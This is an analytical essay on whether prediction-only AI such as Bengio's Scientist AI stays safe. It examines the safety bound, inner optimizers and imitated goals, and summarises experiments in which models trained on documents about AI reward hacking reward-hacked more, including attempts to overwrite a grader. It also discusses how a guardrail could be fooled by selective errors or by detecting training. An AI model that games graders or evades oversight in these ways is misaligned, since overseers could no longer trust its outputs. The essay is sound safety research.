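Even an ideal Predictor might exceed the limit. If each release added just under 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects added up, 1,000 releases would add almost 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the ideal posterior stays within the limit, and say that developers would have to check this for each use. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe option, which may not be true for a system that warns of floods.

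### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Let ν*ₜ*(dangerous) be the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step *t*. The theorem is

ν*ₜ*(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

Both terms depend on sorting Predictors into loss bands. Predictors in the same band have nearly the same value of *J*, and so roughly the same overall accuracy. Of the Predictors that random initialisation could in principle produce, some fraction in each band would be dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may then make dangerous Predictors more common within a band, and *C*_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which it does so, in any band and at any step.

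If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Within every band, the dangerous fraction during training is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall chance is an average of those fractions, weighted by how likely training is to have reached each band, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The bound therefore holds no matter how quickly training moves from inaccurate bands to accurate ones.

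The algebra is sound, but how informative the bound is depends on the size of the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't prove it, and formally they require only that *C*_bad be finite. If *C*_bad were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

They argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm needs many specific errors that fit together, while Predictors of equal accuracy can differ in a vast number of other ways. A geometric calculation makes this precise by treating each Predictor's departure from the posterior as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. If the space has 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and all directions are equally likely, then on average 1% of an arrow's squared length lies in those 100 dimensions. The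 paper's formula puts the chance that 10% or more lies there below 10⁻³¹³.

In real networks, some changes to a Predictor's answers hardly affect *J*. Machine learning researchers call these flat directions. A Predictor can move far in a flat direction without leaving its band, so most Predictors in the band may have done so. If the harmful errors lay in flat directions, an average arrow might have 10% of its squared length there, and a figure of 10% would then be ordinary. Bengio and colleagues accept that the rarity "can collapse" in this way.

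To guard against it, they require that questions about safety get at least a minimum share of the weight in training. This helps, but that share may have to cover a great many questions. If it were spread evenly over a billion questions, wrong answers to 10,000 of them would affect only one part in 100,000 of the share.

*R*_shell is also difficult to measure. Random networks almost never predict well, so in the accurate bands *R*_shell describes networks that initialisation is extremely unlikely to produce. Bengio and colleagues say that neither *R*_shell nor *C*_bad can be computed directly in practice, and suggest using methods from statistical physics to estimate what those bands contain.

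### Whether rarity protects against anything

In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the board game Go to illustrate how rare agents are. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, a player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning. He argued that a Predictor that manipulated people into giving it power would likewise be exponentially rare.

Yet programs that win at Go exist, because their developers rewarded winning. Training also routinely finds accurate predictors, although they are vanishingly rare among random networks. A rare kind of program is unlikely to emerge only if nothing in training leads towards it, so the argument depends heavily on *C*_bad.

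Bengio and colleagues expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariance removes any direct training signal in favour of dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them indirectly, through properties that affect how it updates the weights, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss, but only if those properties happened to correlate with danger. The expectation that *C*_bad is small is plausible if danger is a scattered collection of errors. It is less plausible if danger comes with something that also improves prediction, such as a general ability to plan, because training would then favour that ability. Critics of the design disagree with Bengio and colleagues about whether this kind of planning brings goals with it.

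Counting arguments have also been used to support the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that training might produce schemers, models that behave well in training for the sake of some later goal. His reason was that many different goals would lead a model to do this, while models that are not scheming need fairly specific goals to perform as well. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the same form of reasoning would show that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which is false.

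The objection weakens counting arguments for safety as well. Carlsmith counts goals, and Bengio and colleagues count patterns of answers. Many goals might lead to good behaviour in training, while very few patterns of false answers might add up to any particular harm. Neither count shows what training will produce, because training adjusts weights rather than selecting goals or answers from a list, and one small adjustment can change thousands of answers together.

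### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale of the rarity with a mental health chatbot that has the Predictor as its guardrail. Before the chatbot sends each reply, the Predictor estimates whether the reply would contribute to severe psychological harm. Causing such harm to initially healthy users would take a long period of gradual influence, during which the guardrail would have to misjudge reply after reply.

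They suppose that 100 users each have 100 exchanges in which safety is at stake, which makes 10,000 judgments. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

(1/100)^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that one Predictor in a million contains a single internal feature that makes it underestimate the harm in all 10,000 exchanges. The fraction that makes every error is then about one in a million, however small it was when the errors were independent. The chance of any one error has hardly changed, so testing the judgments one at a time would not reveal the difference. If training then made such Predictors 1,000 times as common, one in 1,000 would be dangerous.

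Bengio and colleagues say that the figure of one in 100 is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They define *R*_shell as the actual fraction of dangerous Predictors, whatever causes their errors, so the theorem still holds if the errors share a cause, but the bound is weaker. The detailed version of their argument includes a term for how much more real initialisation favours dangerous patterns than an even spread would. The term is in an exponent and would have to be about 46,000 to turn 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ into 10⁻⁶. They set it to zero in the idealised case and suggest that cautious initialisation could make it helpful.

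Shared causes are normal in neural networks, and they make coordinated errors easy to produce. The same weights produce all 10,000 judgments, and using one internal feature for many similar questions is efficient. But training might remove a crude shared cause. If a Predictor underestimated psychological harm everywhere, it would also get recorded cases wrong, and *J* would penalise it for thousands of errors at once, which would make those errors easy to correct together.

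A selective cause would be harder for training to remove. An internal feature that lowered harm estimates only when the Predictor was really in use would not raise the loss on the training data. It would also have to recognise real use, and a feature this specific seems less likely to arise by chance. The safety argument depends on how much less likely it is, which cannot be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors. An inner optimizer could be such a cause. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous optimizer would still have to produce the same structured pattern of errors, which they take to be rare whatever causes it. But how rare the pattern is depends on what could cause it, as the shared cause shows.

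The Predictor's internal variables could also drift away from what their words mean. Bengio named this risk when an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He has arguments that it should not happen but said he could not completely rule it out. If the Predictor's notion of "harm" came to leave out slow emotional damage, all the chatbot judgments could be wrong without any intention to deceive. The paper's defence is that a word must fit its paraphrases, translations and logical consequences across the whole dataset, so a shifted meaning should cause contradictions elsewhere. This defence works better for large shifts than for small ones at the edges of a word's meaning, where people disagree and the data are inconsistent anyway.

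### Knowledge that the Predictor does not report

A model may also contain information that its answers leave out. Getting the model to report that information is the problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Explainer helps when the model can put the information into words. Bengio and colleagues expect that if a hidden plan were the best explanation for some of the data, it would appear among the proposed statements, where people could see it. They accept that the network might contain beliefs that never appear in those statements, and they do not claim to have solved ELK.

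They aim for something more limited, which they call epistemic caution. The Predictor may be less confident than the posterior warrants, but it should almost never be confident when the posterior does not justify it. Bengio argues that this is enough for safety, because a guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to stop. Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so he would ask the Predictor about the probability itself, such as whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95. Given the prior and the data, that statement is either true or false.

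The proof of epistemic caution is short because Bengio and colleagues start from a strong assumption, that with enough training the Predictor's answers come close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it is asked in use. An answer must be far from the posterior to be unjustifiably confident, so such answers become vanishingly rare too. But even rare errors can be exploited when the guardrail supervises another AI agent, because that agent may try many versions of an action until one passes, and so find the questions on which the Predictor is overconfident. Bengio and colleagues exclude such adversarial questions from their argument, although they expect the design to be partly resistant to them.

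The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on *C*_bad being small. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and guarded use of the Predictor becomes as safe as guarded use of the posterior. This result needs no assumption about what training favours before that limit, but it gives no figure for how much training is enough.

### Replies and tests

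Some objections to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal also apply to the 2026 version. One LessWrong user, responding to Bengio and colleagues, pointed out that a network trained only to grade chess moves can play chess, unchanged, if someone uses its grades to choose moves. Calling a system a predictor therefore shows very little about whether it can act as an agent. The 2026 paper largely concedes this, acknowledging that a scaffold can make an honest Predictor part of an agent. It claims only that harmful goals are unlikely to arise inside the Predictor.

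Another early response, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the best science comes from actively seeking information, so a system that never does so will fall behind. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold seek the information. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Bengio now believes that the same Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and think it may come too late to matter.

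A response that appeared after the July paper, *AI Safety* (2026), presents Scientist AI as one layer in a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. That would reduce the risk created by the guardrail's dependence on its own Predictor, provided the independent checks did not share the Predictor's errors. Two systems trained on the same data with the same method might well share some errors.

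LawZero lists no experimental test of the bound among its research. It lists a study by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues of whether language models can detect interference with their internal activity. The researchers either masked some of a model's activations, as in the training technique called dropout, or added random noise. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers use dropout in training but not normally afterwards, so a model might use it to detect whether it was being trained. A selective cause of error would need a cue of this sort. The study did not show a model behaving differently because of such a cue, and it did not test Scientist AI Predictors.

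LawZero does not yet have a finished system to test. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

Bengio and colleagues propose tests that could prove them wrong. Researchers could train many Predictors, group them by loss and search each narrow band for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that *R*_shell is not small. Researchers could also test whether gradients or curvature predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they do, that would suggest that *C*_bad is large. A search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence. If a shared cause appeared in one Predictor in a million, researchers would have to train about a million to expect to see it once.

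## The view that reasoning is already a form of acting

The safety bound is of little use if training favours an ability that also makes coordinated errors more likely. Critics of prediction-only training think that planning is such an ability, and that a system that chooses its own thoughts is already learning to plan.

In ordinary next-word training, the program gives the model the real word after each guess, so a guess has no effect on later guesses. With a chain of thought, the model's own words become the input for everything that follows, and the score comes only at the end. Researchers call this kind of problem a Markov decision process, which consists of a situation, a set of available actions, a rule for what situation comes next, and a reward. Here the situation is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, the rule adds that token to the text, and the reward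 is the log-probability of the right answer.

Suppose a model predicting an election can begin its reasoning with either the latest poll or the record of past polling errors. If it had to answer right after this first step, it would give the correct result a probability of 0.6 after starting with the poll and 0.5 after starting with the errors. With further reasoning, the probability rises only to 0.65 if the model started with the poll, but to 0.8 if it started with the errors, because they lead to a correction. Training on the final score therefore teaches the model to start with the past errors, even though its immediate prediction would be better if it started with the poll.

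This model already chooses outputs for their effects, but only for their effects on its own later thoughts and its prediction. A goal-directed disposition concerns effects in the world, and the dispute is over whether anything leads the model to choose outputs for those effects too.

### Decisions inside a computation

A tool AI gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea in 2011, used Google Maps as his example, since it scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that such systems will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person's review takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed, so users will be tempted to remove the person.

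The other part is about intelligence, and it applies directly to predictors. A system with limited computing power has to choose which parts of its input to examine closely, how long to work on a hard case, what to store and what to look up. Somebody or something also has to choose the examples it learns from. Gwern collects many machine learning results, mostly from 2015 to 2019, in which systems that learned to make these choices beat systems that followed fixed rules.

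Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a drug works only above some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to find that dose to within 0.001. Testing doses at random takes on the order of 1,000 tests. If the researcher always tests the middle of the remaining range, 10 tests are enough, because each one halves the range. In general, the number of tests grows with 1/ε for randomly chosen doses and with log(1/ε) for well-chosen ones, where ε is the error the researcher will accept.

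Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can match a tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof compares the best possible system of each kind, so it doesn't show what training will actually produce. It also relies on a very broad idea of action. One of Gwern's examples is attention, in which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Almost every language model uses attention, including models that answer without a chain of thought. If weighting an input counts as acting, even the simplest of these predictors is an agent, and knowing that a system is an agent is little help in judging whether it is dangerous.

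Gwern denies that there is a sharp boundary between reasoning and acting. On this view, many layers lie between the core of an algorithm and the outside world, and a system can do more as it becomes able to model and control more of them. An attention weight, a thought, a search query and an email differ only in how far they are from the core. This is a good reason to expect developers to keep adding layers, but a weaker reason to expect that a system trained to control the inner layers will try to control the outer ones by itself.

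### Predicting a password from its hash

Some prediction problems seem to require planning. In one example from the forum LessWrong, someone writes that they have made up a random password and gives its SHA-256 hash, but the text breaks off just before the password. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. Computing the number is quick, but no published method recovers the text much faster than trying candidates one by one.

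If the password is eight random letters and digits, there are 62⁸ possibilities, or about 218 trillion. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over them has a log loss of 8 × ln 62, about 33. A predictor that finds the right string, which it can check by computing the hash, has a loss of almost zero. At 10 billion guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about six hours. For a password of 16 such characters, it would take about 150 billion years.

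The best predictor therefore has to search and decide how to spend its effort. Suppose it can make a trillion guesses and has the following beliefs about how people make up passwords.

| Kind of password | Chance | Candidates to try |
|---|---|---|
| Common password | 20% | 1 million |
| Dictionary word plus digits | 30% | 100 billion |
| Other string of eight characters | 30% | 218 trillion |
| Longer string | 20% | over 10,000 trillion |

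If it goes through the table in order, it finishes the first two groups with most of its guesses left, and its chance of success is just over 50%. If it uses all its guesses on the third group, its chance is about 0.14%. It also has to decide when to stop searching and what probabilities to report if it has found nothing.

One participant in the discussion objected that a language model has to answer immediately, without intermediate steps, and that ordinary training does not reward it for steering a text towards something easier to predict. Both points are right about next-word training, but a chain of thought lets the model work through intermediate steps. Chain of thought is a slow way to crack a password, because computing one hash takes at least 64 rounds of arithmetic. A practical system would write a program and run it.

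The example strongly supports the claim that accurate prediction can require search, even when the answer is already recorded, but it gives less support to the claim that search brings goals with it. Password-cracking software searches in much the same way, and its only target is the hash someone entered. However, the LessWrong discussion also included the option of paying the author $5 for the answer. A system that considered this option would be planning about the world, and its final score would be the same.

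### Plans that never appear in the text

A model can also plan without writing anything down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word later, and the same representation must make it choose earlier words that fit the later one. Being able to read a future word from a model's internal activity is not enough, because the model may not be using that information.

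In one task, models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected word is "accountant", which needs "an" before it. The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features that represented the planned word, the models did worse on these cases. Amplifying the features fivefold improved the results of models that had made the mistake.

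The models' plans were short. When asked to complete rhyming couplets, the larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often selected it in advance, but they rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B, had a plan at the line break that affected what it wrote next.

These results make it harder to argue that predictors don't plan, although the Qwen-3 models were also trained to follow instructions, so training on prediction may not be the only cause. The planned words, such as "accountant", were targets within a sentence, set by the prompt, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the model had goals about the things those words refer to.

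### How a search comes to have an objective

The more worrying possibility is usually called an inner optimizer. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights, but most of the networks it finds may be more like bottle caps. If it finds a network that runs its own search, that network is an inner optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

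The inner objective need not match the training score. In their example, a developer rewards a system for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The system may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in training. But in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a system that had learned to look for red things might navigate skilfully to the furniture. A reasoning predictor might similarly learn to look for thoughts that end in a confident answer. If confident answers in the training data were usually correct, it would score almost as well as a predictor that looked for accurate answers.

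Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce inner search at all. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Training has *P* bits to spend and must prepare the network for *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. It can build a general search ability worth *x* bits, at a cost of *f*(*x*), and divide the rest of its effort among the *N* situations. The best choice is the *x* that maximises

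(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*².

| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Best *x* | Share of effort spent on building search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 5 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% |

As situations become more varied, preparing a response to each one in advance eventually works less well than training a system to search for a response when it is needed. The cost function here is invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model. But search helps most when situations are highly varied, and a general forecaster faces an enormous variety of questions.

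Two other conditions they list also fit reasoning predictors. A chain of thought lets a system save intermediate results, which gives it more time to search. A system that predicts people also has to model how they pursue their aims, and it might reuse the same machinery to pursue aims of its own.

However, choosing good thoughts does not always involve search. The networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained to multiply learned to write longer answers because long answers were more often correct, with no sign that they compared long answers with short ones. Similarly, a model predicting football may begin with injuries just because training has made that opening likely. A model that has learned to produce good thoughts has an objective only if it considers several possible thoughts and ranks them by some standard. If it does this, it has an objective by definition. A long chain of thought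 in which the model tries an approach, judges it and goes back to try another looks more like this kind of ranking than a fixed opening does, though even trying and judging could be learned routines.

### What would carry the objective outside the computation

An objective of this sort can still be harmless. Two systems could both be good at the password task but have different objectives. The first looks for a string that produces the given hash. No event in the world can change which strings do so, and finding one fully achieves the system's objective. The second looks for whatever will get its answer marked correct. It could do this by finding the string, but also by buying the password from its owner or tampering with the marking.

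For an inner objective to become a goal about the world, the system must rank its possible thoughts and answers by their effects on something outside the computation. It must also consider ways to bring about those effects through events in the world. If it considered only which string to submit, a system with the goal of being marked correct would do the same search as a harmless system.

Training could plausibly meet both requirements. A capable forecaster already knows that people sell information and that computers store marks, because it needs such facts to make predictions. Its ability to plan may be general, and restricting it to the inside of a computation might take extra machinery that we have no reason to expect training to produce.

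Bengio and colleagues argued the opposite in their 2025 paper. They defined a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another when all else is equal. A predictor that considers injuries before forecasting a match is not goal-directed in this sense, because it has no preference about who wins. They also argued that a hidden goal takes extra information to describe, and that their design gives longer theories a lower prior probability. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable under that prior. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the system needs for its predictions.

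The penalty for length applies to the theories that the system uses to explain data, but not obviously to the network's weights, where an inner optimizer would be. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour inner optimizers, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of turns for one complicated maze. Both arguments could hold, since search may shorten the description while a goal unrelated to prediction would lengthen it. The difficult case is an objective such as "be marked correct", which is about as short as "find the correct answer" and leads to the same behaviour in training.

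A predictor with no goal of its own can also produce a plan that creates an agent with one. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal. The tool itself may well be the most powerful resource available, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. One reader replied that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would have no reason to do this. The response was that the plan could still have this effect even if the tool stopped after suggesting it. As with the burglar's plan, though, the goal comes from the person who asked.

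### The chess classifier and the self-aware scientist

Readers on LessWrong raised two objections to the 2025 Scientist AI paper. The first, the chess objection, is that a network trained to grade moves becomes a player once someone uses its grades to choose moves. This challenges the paper's contrast between a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, and a classifier, which has no goals.

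But the same network would work equally well for losing if the code around it played the move with the lowest grade. The preference for winning is in the code that picks the move, where anyone can read and change it.

A defender of the design proposed distinguishing agents from truthful oracles by whether a system's outputs depend on how people will respond to them. An agent's outputs do, because it selects them to cause an outcome, while a truthful oracle gives the same answer however people respond. Suppose a player started doing the reverse of whatever the chess system recommended. An adviser that aimed to make the player win would learn to recommend bad moves, but a system that only graded moves would keep giving the same grades.

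This test gives a split result for a reasoning predictor. The part of the model that chooses thoughts adapts to how the rest of the model responds. If thinking about injuries started to make predictions worse, training would make such thoughts rarer. So the system behaves like an agent toward its own later reasoning. This kind of training does not settle whether it also behaves like one toward the people who read its predictions. The chess example is also more troubling for a reasoning predictor, because the step that picks the best option has moved from readable code into the weights.

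The same defender argued that danger grows as training depends more on outcomes, as those outcomes take longer to arrive, and as more events in the world come between the system's outputs and its score. Training a system on a company's share price over several years is near the dangerous end, and scoring its outputs directly is near the safe end. Another reader accepted this ordering but pointed to an indirect risk. If systems at the safe end are less capable for a given amount of computation, developers will use more computation to compensate, which may bring back some of the agency they had avoided. Nobody in the exchange knew how large this effect would be.

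The second LessWrong objection is to the 2025 paper's claim that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in) and no persistent goals. A critic replied that a system good enough at forming hypotheses about the world would probably form some about itself, since it is part of the world. The critic added that any mismatch between the system's picture of the world and reality could act like a persistent goal. For example, a predictor that always overrated one drug would push thousands of doctors towards it, just as a system with the goal of selling that drug would.

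Bengio and colleagues had proposed keeping no memory between questions and leaving the AI out of the questions put to it. If a question had to mention the AI, it could stipulate that the AI was disconnected from the world. These measures make it harder for a system to learn about its situation over time, but they do not remove anything already in its weights. The same weights answer every question, so a bias towards one drug would persist from one question to the next. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues no longer depend on keeping the system ignorant of its situation. They rely instead on consequence-invariance, and now want the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers.

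### Separating the proposer from the estimator

RLP uses one network for both the thoughts and the prediction, whereas Scientist AI splits these between the Explainer and the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". A false statement in a chain of thought can raise a model's confidence. If the Explainer proposes a false statement, the Predictor should give it a low probability, and it will have little effect on the answer.

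Gwern's argument still applies to the Explainer, because picking statements worth considering is a decision about where to spend effort. The separation would prevent an Explainer with a goal of its own from setting the final probability directly, but it could still influence that probability by leaving statements out.

The 2025 paper suggests training the component that writes explanations as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains a model to produce the output with the highest reward. Suppose three explanations have rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tends towards always giving the first, but a GFlowNet gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. GFlowNet training therefore puts less pressure on the model to favour any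 single result.

A GFlowNet's temperature controls how strongly it favours high rewards, and Bengio and colleagues note that changing it can turn the GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. If the developer raises each reward in the example to the tenth power, the first explanation appears 99.4% of the time. A developer who wants better forecasts from fewer explanations would have a reason to make the GFlowNet favour high rewards more strongly.

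Hubinger and colleagues also suggest writing the search by hand and letting the network supply only the standard for judging results. The best programs for chess and Go work roughly this way. A scaffold that queries a Predictor could do the same for some problems, and the network would gain less from developing its own search. This remedy does not cover the Explainer, because the Explainer is a learned model.

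### If every answer is already on file

Much of the case against the predictor stands even if a developer takes every question from closed records, scores only the final prediction and gives the system no tools. In the example, the password was on file from the start, and search lowered the loss anyway. Training would still reward thoughts for what they lead to, and it could still produce an inner optimizer whose objective only resembled accuracy.

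Other parts of the case are weaker for a system confined to old records. It cannot design an experiment or ask for new data, so Gwern's arguments about gathering information apply only to choosing among stored data. The commercial advantage of agents gives developers a reason to abandon fixed data, but it is not part of the network's training signal. If the developer scores each question separately and the system carries no memory between questions, training rewards a thought only for the prediction it leads to and does not directly reinforce plans that span many questions.

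Scores on fixed data cannot distinguish a system that looks for the right string from one that looks for a way to be marked correct, because both score the same when searching is the only method available. Which one emerges depends on which is easier for training to find, and neither Hubinger's argument from compression nor Bengio's from extra bits settles that. A contained experiment could tell them apart by adding an option that was never available in training, such as an owner who offers to change the password to match the guess. Only the system that looks for a way to be marked correct would have a reason to accept.

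## The view that goals come from imitated text, not from reasoning

A system that accepted the owner's offer to change the password may not have learned to do so from its score. Language models learn from text full of people who take bribes, cut corners and pursue all kinds of ambitions. On one influential view, any goals a predictor shows come from this text. The model behaves as if it had goals because it predicts people and characters who have them, and reasoning only makes the imitation more coherent and capable.

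### A predictor and the characters it predicts

Proponents of this view call a language model a simulator and compare it to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person planning a robbery, but only the person has a goal. Similarly, a model continuing a crime story will generate plans for a break-in while the burglar is speaking, then plans for an arrest if the next chapter belongs to the detective. The model can imitate a character with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own limit. Improving its predictions does not make it a more skilled burglar, because it also has to predict clumsy burglars accurately.

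The text so far often doesn't show who wrote it. If an anonymous message could come from a worried customer or a fraudster, the model's prediction averages what each would write next, weighted by how likely each one is. Further sentences narrow the possibilities, so a chain of thought can determine what kind of person the model imitates, as well as what that person is thinking about. The most likely author may be an AI. A model asked to continue a brilliant engineering paper dated 2040 might imitate whatever goals it predicts the AI systems of 2040 will have.

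According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a 2026 version of this view, later training for conversation mainly refines one simulated character, the assistant. Anthropic leaves open whether that training also gives the model goals beyond producing plausible text. It thinks the account may fit less well as this training becomes longer and more intensive.

A forecaster that imitates a character could slant its probabilities toward that character's interests. Suppose a model continues an article in which a campaign manager states her candidate's chance of winning. If the evidence supports 50% but she would claim 70%, the accurate continuation is 70%. Training on recorded election results would correct this slant, because reporting 70% for events that happen half the time gives a worse average Brier score (0.29) than reporting 50% (0.25). But it might not correct a slant that appears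 only on kinds of questions the records do not cover.

### Experiments with text about misbehaving AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how imitation could produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. Much online text contains speculation that AI will be hard to control. A model could learn from this text that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave, and then misbehave when it plays the part of one. The paper proposes filtering out such text, though this might reduce the model's abilities.

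Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this with invented documents about Claude in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other said Claude never does it, but neither contained demonstrations. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set also raised the share of responses whose private reasoning discussed maximising reward, from 0.5% to 7.3%.

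Realistic later training removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the program that graded the model's code. But Hu and colleagues also took models that showed very little reward-seeking after later training and placed them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. The models trained on the first set of documents became substantially more reward-seeking than the others, apparently because the documents had left a tendency that ordinary tests did not reveal.

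Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two actions to choose between. In one, the model could build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The team had generated thousands of documents about AIs in situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503. The table shows the percentage of harmful choices before any training for conversation.

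| Text used in training | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | **9** | **6** |

The invented documents made up only about 1% of the text. Those about well-behaved AI had a large effect on both sets of questions, while those about misbehaving AI had a small effect that did not carry over to the second set. These questions mostly measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, so the experiment supports the imitation view fairly directly. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do over a long piece of work.

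OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes trying to repeat the result on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about maths, code and similar problems. The copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less. On most tests of conversation, the first two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests where the models carried out tasks, OpenAI found no significant difference on average.

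A possible explanation is that reading about misbehaviour of either kind helped the models recognise it, which would make later training more effective. Whatever the cause, training to reason weakened the influence of the imitated text in this experiment and did not increase the influence of the misbehaving characters.

### When an imitated motive survives further training

The text a model reads can matter most where later training leaves its motive undetermined. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models read documents about different codes of conduct, then received identical fine-tuning, and came to hold different values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how robust such effects are. Its models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who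 follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

The team then trained the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when the team replaced 164 of the training assignments (2%) with cases that favoured the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the two groups of models described and endorsed the charter about equally often.

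Training on recorded answers resembles the first case wherever an imitated motive makes no difference to accuracy. If a forecaster has picked up a campaign manager's loyalties but reports honest probabilities on every recorded election, removing those loyalties would not improve its score. Training on a modest number of questions where loyalty reduces accuracy might be enough to change its forecasts. The comparison is encouraging for developers who can find such questions, but they would have to know which loyalties to look for.

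The training method also matters. When Baines and colleagues trained a different model by reinforcement learning without letting it think first, reading about the charter made only an 8-point difference to its choices, compared with 34 points under imitation of correct assignments, even though the reinforcement learning assignments favoured neither motive. A version that did think first often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. So an imitated motive can appear in a chain of thought without controlling the result. The team could not tell whether the model was ignoring the charter or had forgotten some of its rules.

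### Why an imitated agent plays badly

Predicting what an expert will do is different from being able to do it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which even a perfect predictor makes a poor agent.

The first concerns information that the expert had and the model lacks. Suppose a model learns from the records of a trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise. Every purchase in the records precedes a profit. The model cannot see what the trader saw, so when it imitates the trader, it buys or sells at random. But once it has written "buy", it treats the purchase as evidence that the stock will rise and confidently predicts a profit. Language models make a similar mistake when they guess the author of a paper and then treat the guess as a fact. Likewise, if a model invents an injury to a striker in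 its chain of thought, the invention could distort its forecast of a football match.

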